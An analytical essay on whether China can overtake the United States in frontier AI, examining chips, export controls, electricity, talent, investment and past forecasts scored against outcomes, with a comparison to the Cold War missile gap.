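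The unrest data are also a problem for Harari's argument. Chinese censors generally let the media report local unrest, and some researchers think this helps the central government learn what local officials would rather hide. If so, even a government with excellent surveillance depends on information from people outside its chain of command.

### Whether autocracies can innovate

Academics have long made the opposite claim, that authoritarian countries cannot innovate at the frontier. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call institutions extractive if they let a small elite take wealth from everyone else. A country with such institutions can grow for decades by moving workers from farms to factories and adopting foreign technology, as the Soviet Union did. But new technology creates new fortunes and rival centres of power, so the elite has reason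 to block it. People also invent less if the state can seize what they build. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expected China's growth to fade once it had used up the gains from catching up.

Lind accepts that rulers face this dilemma but thinks China's leaders have found a way to manage it. In *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, Hendrix (2026) summarises her idea as a strategy for keeping political dominance while limiting the economic damage of repression. In Lind's account, the Communist Party relies more on subtle censorship and digital surveillance than on open violence. It also gives universities and private companies some freedom and spends heavily on research and education. Most of DeepSeek's engineers, for example, trained in China.

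Her theory explains why China can compete, but it doesn't predict that China will win. She says that smart authoritarians are not better equipped to innovate than democracies, and that they aim to balance growth against the survival of the regime. The theory is also hard to disprove, because it is consistent with both a crackdown and the end of one. It would count against the theory if Chinese companies went on innovating just as fast through many years of tightening control, or if they stopped innovating when the Party loosened control.

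The work of DeepSeek and Moonshot refutes the strong version of the pessimists' claim. Kimi K3, released in July, was one of the world's three highest-scoring models on a broad index, so companies under an extractive regime have done more than copy an old technology cheaply. When it came out, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena rankings, told Fortune that it might be the biggest release of the year and that open Chinese models were starting to surpass closed American ones. That was too generous, given K3's poor results in research mathematics and hacking.

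Chinese developers have never held the top place on Epoch AI's index, which is consistent with a weaker claim that autocracies can come close to the frontier but cannot push it forward for long. This is poor evidence about political systems, though, because Japan, Germany and France are democracies and have not held the top place either. Because the United States has been the only leader so far, the effect of its institutions is hard to separate from the effects of its capital, chips and concentration of researchers. Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction also concerns decades, and the contest over language models is only a few years old.

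### Where the state does make a difference

The Chinese state has a much better record in manufacturing. Lind reports that China has more than 80 percent of the world's capacity to make solar panels, that it overtook Japan as the largest car exporter in 2023, and that the Chinese company DJI sells more than 70 percent of commercial drones. State planning has also given China a very large electricity supply, which helps it run chips that are less efficient.

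Industries such as solar panels and power lines suit government support better than frontier models do. Officials know what a good panel or power line is, can count how many are built, and can support dozens of producers until competition and scale bring costs down. They can't specify next year's best model, because the leading developers keep changing both the methods and the goal. A subsidised factory can still sell panels a little worse than the best. A model that is months behind can also find buyers, as cheap Chinese models have, but it doesn't give its country the lead.

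Deployment is somewhere between the two. In 2025 the government's "AI Plus" policy called for the use of AI across the economy and a thriving open-source ecosystem. The state can tell public offices and state-owned companies to adopt AI, and open-weight models make this easier. Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

Official encouragement doesn't fully explain why Chinese developers turned to open models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied public language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy changes, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese increase is about one more copy of each project every seven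 weeks, and the gap between Chinese and American projects was largest around export controls on chips. This is a correlation, and Chinese policy had favoured open source since 2015. But the pattern suggests that developers were also responding to a chip shortage that their government had not been able to fix.

The state may matter more to frontier AI if physical infrastructure becomes the main limit on progress. China can build power stations quickly, but more electricity will do little to improve its best models until its developers can get enough advanced chips to use it.

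## Chips, electricity, talent and money

Many analysts think compute decides how far behind Chinese developers are. In its policy paper, Anthropic grants that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but says a shortage of compute limits their ability to keep up. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

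More compute lets a company train larger models and serve more customers, but companies use most of their compute for experiments, such as checking whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one. A company short of chips can test fewer ideas, so it may fall behind before its final training run begins.

### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip that performs half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100e. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

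Much of this compute comes from American chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and fall just below the export limits.

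Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of 170 megawatts. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the chips could draw. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. The site's electrical substation and backup generators are about the size these estimates imply.

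The compute gap between the United States and China is smaller for the countries as a whole than for their leading developers. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent, a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. For leading developers, IFP estimates a ratio of about 16 to 1, including compute that the Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, China divides its compute among many competing companies, while several American technology giants each have more than all their Chinese competitors combined.

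### How the export controls work

The United States has tightened its export controls in steps, mostly to close gaps that companies found in the previous version. The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and some of the equipment for making them, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS chose which chips to restrict partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for China that complied with the rule. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on H800s.

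In October 2023 BIS replaced its test of chips' connection speed with a test of performance density, meaning processing power relative to the chip's size. The new rules also covered less capable chips and more countries through which buyers might route them (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data, to the controls (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

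The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In July 2025 it again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that it had blocked a few months before. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case. One condition limits the exported processing power to half of what the seller ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But Beijing objected to the purchases, and by mid-May Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.

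Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export. Data centres for Chinese customers spread across Southeast Asia. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

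The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Anyone who exports advanced chips now needs a licence if they know, or have good reason to think, that a data centre outside the United States will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

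An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,832 TPP, so the limit is equivalent to 758 H100s. Four of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks would exceed it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. Sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

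Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power. A site just below the limit could perform at most 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. At a third of that rate, it would take about three months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as R1 and probably took far more compute. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could in principle rent there.

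### What Huawei can supply

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and it is a long way from replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates their output in 2026 as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e |

Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100. China's main chip foundry, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. SMIC also discards more of what it makes. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that 26 percent of SMIC's chips at this level work, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's.

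Memory is the tighter limit for now. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or 16 percent, contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The others use slower memory, old stock from South Korea or smuggled parts. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will remain three or four years behind Nvidia in chip performance through 2030 or longer.

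Huawei's Ascend chips are better suited to running models than to training them. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 performs 3.4 times as many operations per dollar as the best Ascend 950. But the two chips move about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar, which is often what limits how fast a trained model can write an answer. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers probably get less of the advertised performance.

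### Whether the shortage is holding Chinese developers back

Chinese companies felt the shortage first when they tried to serve customers. In July 2025 Moonshot apologised to users because Kimi K2 was so slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Both companies still trained good models.

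The new rule threatens training as well. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that this six-month interval could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, because it could not find enough in China. K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for compute in Europe.

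These are forecasts, and they assume a complete cut-off. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has already happened, but it is weaker evidence about compute than it looks, because the rule took effect only 11 days before the model was due at the end of November. The rule may matter more from now on, since GLM-5.5 is a new model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a 750-billion-parameter model.

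There are also signs that Chinese developers can work around the shortage. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that o1 worked. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Training a large model on Chinese chips is harder, because thousands of them must work together for months. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

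### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Amodei disagreed with the many people who concluded from R1 that the export controls had failed. He argued that efficient models make controls matter more, because a company that can do more with each chip gains more from every additional one. His argument is correct but incomplete, because efficiency helps the side with fewer chips catch up only if the other side can't copy it. American developers can adopt efficient methods too, especially when DeepSeek publishes them, and if both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold.

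Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own industry. AI Central argues that each American policy reversal taught Chinese planners that Washington could cut off access to American chips at any time. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers turned towards compressing models and running them with less compute, although they can't show that the controls caused the shift. Beijing has told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese chips.

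Beijing would probably have wanted its own chips even without export controls. Its 2017 plan named high-end chips as a weakness, and it turned down the H200 when Washington offered it. The controls have most likely made the effort more urgent, but four years later Huawei still makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Selling China chips to discourage substitutes would also have given its developers much more compute in the meantime. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. It estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would have reduced that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending partly on how many chips China wanted.

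The critics have a better case about the long run. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. The restrictions may therefore give the United States a longer lead now but leave it with less influence later.

### Electricity

China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and Heffernan believes that energy will settle the contest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested that China could make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many, since it has so much energy. But ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that China can't make enough of the weaker chips either.

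Huawei's chips need only a small part of China's electricity. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The United States also gets more computing from the same amount of electricity, because Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit.

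A power shortage could still slow American companies. Morgan Stanley expects data centres in the United States to be short of about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028. But the shortage would have to be extreme to remove the American advantage in compute. If half of the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 stood idle, the other half would still provide 13 times as much compute as Huawei's entire output. Electricity may become decisive in the 2030s if China solves its problems with memory and manufacturing and American companies still can't connect their data centres to the grid.

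### Researchers

More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, and many work for American institutions. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Pay may be part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

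The Carnegie figure shows that few of these researchers left, but it doesn't count younger ones who never came. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more Chinese researchers are staying in China. China has enough good researchers to build models near the frontier. But they have fewer chips for testing their ideas, so a Chinese team will probably make slower progress than an equally talented American one.

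### Costs and investment

Chinese developers' costs are low partly because they are behind. Distillation, for example, saves them work that American companies have already paid for. DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for about $6 million helped start the idea that Chinese developers need very little money, but Epoch AI considers many claims about how cheap R1 was overstated. A final training run is also only part of the cost, and MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on their final runs.

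The Americans have far more money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures for private investment in AI in 2025 and a Goldman Sachs projection of the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
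| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 to 1 |

The first comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out what Chinese governments invest through guidance funds. China's third national fund for the chip industry alone has $47.5 billion, though it will spend that over many years. The private investment figures probably also leave out much of what companies fund themselves. DeepSeek, for example, had no outside investors in 2025 and would have added little or nothing to the Chinese total. The ratio for capital spending better reflects the money developers can use, but a dollar buys less compute in China when they have to spend it on Huawei's chips.

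### How much of the lag compute explains

IFP calculated from past progress that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put American developers about 13 months ahead. Each increase in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so the lag grows with the number of doublings between the two sides. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes 3.25 months for each:

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute / Chinese compute).

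The other ratios would imply quite different lags.

| Comparison | Ratio | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| All high-end AI compute, 2025 (Just Security) | 5 to 1 | 8 months |
| Compute available to leading developers (ChinaTalk) | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Output in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei (Epoch AI) | 26 to 1 | 15 months |
| AI compute each country makes (80,000 Hours) | 50 to 1 | 18 months |

The measured lag is about seven months, and the gap in compute is enough to explain all of it at any of these ratios. At 16 to 1, the gap implies a lag about six months longer than the measured one, so something must be helping Chinese developers make up the difference. IFP thinks it is distillation. At 5 to 1, the implied lag would be almost the same as the measured one. The 16 to 1 ratio is more relevant, because national totals include chips that developers of frontier models can't use. But IFP campaigns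 for stricter controls, and its estimate of the lag assumes that past trends apply to both countries.

A lot of compute doesn't guarantee a good model. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 performed poorly for their size, and guesses that the same is true of ByteDance's Doubao Pro. But a large advantage in compute gives a country more chances to produce the best model, even if some of its companies use their compute poorly.

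The new rule should provide a better test in 2027. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If compute determines the lag, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the other two. American companies are also restricting distillation, which complicates the comparison. But Chan expects the two measures to affect different releases. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, so losing it should weaken updates to existing models. A lack of rented compute should delay new flagships, which need large pre-training runs.

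The effect on China as a whole may be modest. Before the rule, IFP had expected China to have 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If China lost all the rented compute and replaced none of it, the formula would add slightly less than two months to the lag. Moonshot, which built the best Chinese model of 2026, would lose much more.

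## Forecasts since 2017 and what their failure shows

A shortage of compute can account for China's present lag, but the people who predicted after 2017 that China would take the lead paid little attention to compute. They looked at its numbers of users, graduates and research papers, and at its government's determination. Several of their deadlines have passed, so those predictions can be checked, as can the claims that China was years behind.

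### What the forecasters said

Eric Schmidt made the best-known forecast in November 2017, when he chaired both Google's parent company and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board. He said that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. According to *Google Exec* (2017), he then added, "The government said that." He was partly repeating the goals of Beijing's plan, published that July. He himself assumed that the American lead would last five more years and that China would then catch up very fast, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). On that assumption, China would catch up in 2022 at the earliest, two years later than in the version people usually quote.

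*China May Overtake US in AI Research* (2019), by Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, made a narrower projection. It ranked more than two million papers by citations and extended the trend of the previous five years in a straight line. On that trend, China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025. Cady and Etzioni noted that Americans still won far more best-paper awards. TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* (2019) nevertheless treated such findings as confirmation that China was on course to match American expertise by 2020. Kai-Fu Lee had good reason to welcome the projection, but he thought China would take longer.

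In August 2020 Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* They expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years and China to pass it soon after. They cited China's data, population and national determination, and drew much of their evidence from applications. Chinese consumers had spent $19 trillion by phone in 2018, and the speech company iFlytek had 700 million users, almost twice as many as Apple's Siri.

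Other predictions of Chinese victory are less clear. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank, said there was no expectation that the United States would come out on top, but the quotation in ITIF's *US Export Controls Are No Guarantee Against China's AI Advances* (2019) gives no date. BusinessLIVE's *China heading for global dominance in key emerging technologies* (2021) reports that Nicolas Chaillan, who had resigned as the Pentagon's first chief software officer, said in 2021 both that the contest was already over and that America would have no chance in 15 to 20 years. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) connected the remark with his frustration at American regulation. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* reports that within hours he was instead saying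 China was "nanoseconds behind".

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) reported that Chinese researchers put their own language models at least two or three years behind, and used this estimate to argue that no Chinese surge was imminent. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chips would probably catch up, but over 10 to 15 years.

Chinese developers disagree about their chances of taking the lead. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, the moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would lead the world in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20 percent and called even that very optimistic, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, by Liu, quotes him as saying "below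 20 percent". Yao Shunyu of Tencent, formerly of OpenAI, thought the probability was quite high. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, warned in his talk that the gap might still be widening, because most American models were closed.

The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* offers the clearest test. It predicts that a Chinese developer will top a major leaderboard, and wins on narrow tasks don't count. Some people thought this had nearly happened in July 2026, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*.

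| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Main reasons | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017, Schmidt | "by 2025, they will be better than us" | 2020, 2025 and 2030 | Beijing's commitment; US cuts to research and limits on immigration | Missed in 2020 and 2025; 2030 open |
| 2019, Cady and Etzioni | China leads in highly cited papers | 2019, 2020 and 2025 | Five-year trend | Largely borne out for papers; top 1 percent unclear |
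| April 2019, Castro | "no expectation that the US will come out on top" | None | Chinese investment; no US plan | Too vague to score |
| August 2020, Allison and Schmidt | China will "catch up and pass us quickly thereafter" | Soon after 2025 | Data, population, determination | US lead lasted as predicted; overtaking has not happened |
| October 2021, Chaillan | "already a done deal" | 2021, and 2036–2041 | Slow change in the US military | First claim false for frontier models; second open |
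| June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding | China trails by "years, not months" | The present | Reliance on foreign research; chips; censorship | Overstated the lag |
| Early 2025, Amodei | Chinese chips need "10 to 15 years" | 2035–2040 | Complex supply chain; controls on equipment | Open |
| 2025, State of AI Report | A Chinese developer tops a major leaderboard | October 2026 | Narrow gap in 2025 | Apparently missed; Kimi K3 reached third on the Intelligence Index |
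| November 2025, Huang | "China is going to win the AI race" | None | Cheap energy; looser rules | Too vague to score |
| January 2026, Lin | 20 percent chance of a Chinese leader | 2029–2031 | US has 10 to 100 times the compute | Open |
| January 2026, Yao | Chance is "quite high" | 2029–2031 | Speed at reproducing discoveries | Open and vague |
| July 2026, Axios | The US lead is gone | The present | Kimi K3's test results | Wrong on broad indexes; nine-point US lead by September |

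*The Sino-American tech race* puts China's overtaking of the United States in highly cited AI research in 2019, slightly earlier than Cady and Etzioni had projected for the top 10 percent of papers by citations. Their projection was therefore a decent forecast of highly cited research, but readers who took it as a forecast about AI in general were mistaken.

Allison and Schmidt were right about the narrow American lead. In late July 2025, five years after their essay, Alibaba's best model was within two points of the American leader on Epoch AI's index, though the gap then widened.

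Toner, Xiao and Ding made an error of similar size in the other direction. The lag on Epoch AI's index never exceeded 14 months, at least ten months less than the estimate they reported. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published the same month, Ding said more accurately that Chinese developers had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on benchmarks. The longer estimate came from private conversations, and people inside an industry may judge it more harshly than its test results warrant.

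Exaggerating how far behind China used to be also makes its recent progress look faster. DW wrote in July 2026 that China had gone from as much as five years behind to only a few months behind in what seemed like the blink of an eye. No measurement since 2023 supports the five-year figure.

### How much a missed forecast proves

A missed forecast lowers the probability of the theory behind it. How much it does so depends on how surprising the outcome would be if the theory were true. Suppose that in 2017 someone gave a 50 percent chance to the theory that data and organisation are decisive, meaning strong enough to outweigh America's other advantages within about ten years. Since then no Chinese developer has had the strongest general-purpose model. Suppose this record had a probability of 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.8 if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability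 in the light of evidence, then gives

P(true | record) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The record is a quarter as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, so even odds become 1 to 4, and the theory's probability falls from 50 to 20 percent. Someone who started at 80 percent would end at 50, and someone who started at 20 percent would end at about 6, so they would still disagree.

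Repeating this update for each failed forecast would be a mistake. Five updates would cut the probability from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, which is too large a drop because the forecasts share one argument and are tested against the same record. Schmidt is behind two of the entries in the table.

The 0.8 may be too high because it accounts only for the American lead. Chinese models also stayed fairly close, which is less likely if China had no special advantage. If including that fact lowers the 0.8 to 0.45 and leaves the 0.2 unchanged, the theory's probability is 31 percent.

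Even a large fall would not identify the cause of the American lead, since compute, capital and a concentration of researchers would each have made that lead likely. Evidence about how developers train their models, such as how little consumer data helps them, is much more informative about causes than a missed date.

Allison and Schmidt, like Lee, had said that the United States would have the advantage if the coming decade brought breakthroughs and not just wider use of known methods. Language models were such a breakthrough. The missed forecast is therefore evidence mostly against their guess about whether breakthroughs would come, and much less against their view that China is good at applying known methods.

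They had good evidence about payments, drones and voice assistants, but its narrow range should have made them more cautious about that guess. In *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Ding describes what he calls the AI abstraction problem. People pick a field where China may be ahead, such as face recognition, and assume that the same holds for AI as a whole.

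### Whether the chip controls spoiled the test

The 0.2 is the more doubtful input. The forecasters assumed that Chinese companies could keep buying the chips they needed, but in October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the best ones to China. Allison and Schmidt did expect the United States to stay ahead in advanced chips, but they thought that "brain power matters more than computing power". They also noted that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 116.

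A defender of the theory can therefore say that the controls hid an advantage. Suppose there is an even chance that the controls were strong enough to hide it, and that if they were, the record was 90 percent likely even with the theory true. The probability of the record if the theory is true then rises from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and the theory's probability falls only to 41 percent.

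But American developers already led in language models when Chinese companies could still buy the best chips. Chinese developers took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 during that period. Toner and her colleagues found 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three on Chinese-made ones. One thing Chinese developers lacked at the time was OpenAI's method of using human feedback to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions. Ding saw nothing like it in the 26 Chinese models he reviewed from 2020 to 2022. He thought this was mainly because laboratories at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet commercial targets and had less freedom to experiment.

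The controls also took effect slowly. Amodei notes that Nvidia's H800 kept reaching China until the 2023 rule, and that developers soon worked around the chip's slower connections. With the controls in place, China's lag fell from at least a year and a half to about seven months. The controls can't explain why China was behind in 2022, though they may explain why it hasn't caught up since.

The calculation can take account of this by splitting the record at October 2022. An American lead up to that date was perhaps 50 percent likely if the theory is true, since Schmidt himself had expected the lead to last about that long, and 90 percent likely if it is false. For the years since then, with the controls in force, 60 and 95 percent seem reasonable. Multiplying the two ratios gives

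(0.5 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.95) = 0.35,

and even odds become 0.35 to 1, or 26 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they are fairly generous to the theory, and it still loses about half its probability. The objection about chips is a good reason to update less, and a poor reason not to update at all.

### Whether a late forecast is a false one

Schmidt's 2025 deadline passed while American models held the top places, so that part of his forecast was false. Supporters of an overtaking forecast can also say that China is late, but this defends only the broader claim that China will overtake at some point. No missed date can disprove that claim, so it is of little use to anyone planning for the next few years.

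A forecast that missed its date still gives some information about how fast China is catching up. Schmidt gave no probability, but suppose he meant that China had an 80 percent chance of taking the lead between the end of 2017 and the end of 2025. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 18 percent a year. On the same assumption, Lin's 20 percent chance over three to five years is about 4 to 7 percent a year.

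| | Chance per year | Chance of no Chinese lead in nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent within eight years | 18% | 16% |
| Lin, 20 percent within three years | 7% | 51% |
| Lin, 20 percent within five years | 4% | 67% |

Nine years without a Chinese lead are three to four times as likely at Lin's pace as at the faster one. The chance of a Chinese lead probably rose as Chinese developers came closer, and a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking would raise it again. But anyone who now moves the predicted date from 2025 to 2030 should explain why the next few years will differ from the last nine.

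Forecasters who said China would stay behind can't extend their deadlines in the same way. Toner and her colleagues estimated where China stood when they wrote, so later events can't make their estimate right. Their broader judgment that China was not about to surge ahead has held up better than their numerical estimate.

### The missile gap

Americans had overestimated a rival's technology before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in the following weeks it launched the first two satellites. American politicians soon warned of a "missile gap". The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes an internal review from 1968 that lists the intelligence agencies' estimates. The true counts come from a later estimate published by the State Department and from Greg Thielmann's account in the Arms Control Association's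 *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

| Estimate or count | Date it applies to | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Possibly 500 |
| Estimate of February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| True number deployed | End of 1960 | 2 |
| True number of first-generation launchers | Whole programme | 4 |

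The analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor, but very little about production and deployment. The CIA (1975) calls this an "information gap of major proportions", which closed only in late 1961. Until then, the analysts reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not prove there were none. That reasoning was sound, but it gave them no basis for limiting their estimates. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some.

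They filled the gap with assumptions about what Moscow would want. The Soviet Union could build many missiles and had reason to, so they projected a large and steady build-up. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for the next. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer to the truth about ICBMs. Thielmann says that until January 1960 the published American figures described what the Soviet Union could deploy, but most people read them as forecasts of what it would deploy.

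The missile gap also shows that a country can approach a forecast level late without taking the lead. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational launchers, not very far below the number projected for mid-1961. Judged only on Soviet missiles, the forecast was off by about two years. But the public argument was about who would be ahead, and throughout the supposed gap the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union. Chinese models have likewise reached levels that would have led the world a year earlier, but by the time they did, American models had improved further.

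AI forecasters had much better information than the missile analysts. Outsiders can test a Chinese open-weight model within days, so an exaggerated claim about existing models should not last four years. But the forecasters made a similar mistake about the future when they inferred what China would do from what it could do with its data and engineers. Some also relied on the rival's own account. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, and he told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Beijing's 2017 plan was more sober, but Schmidt still presented its goals as a timetable.

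Toner and her colleagues used the missile gap to warn Americans against overestimating China, but in the same article they overstated how far it lagged. The missile gap is a good reason to check an alarming estimate, though it can't show that a particular estimate is too high.

### Who gains from a high estimate

During the missile gap, the Air Force, which stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, consistently gave higher figures than the other services. The Army often dissented with lower ones. John F. Kennedy relied on the Air Force's figures in his presidential campaign, although Eisenhower's officials had given him lower ones. Thielmann is careful about motives because they are hard to establish, but he points out that people with the expertise to judge a threat often work for organisations that benefit from a large one.

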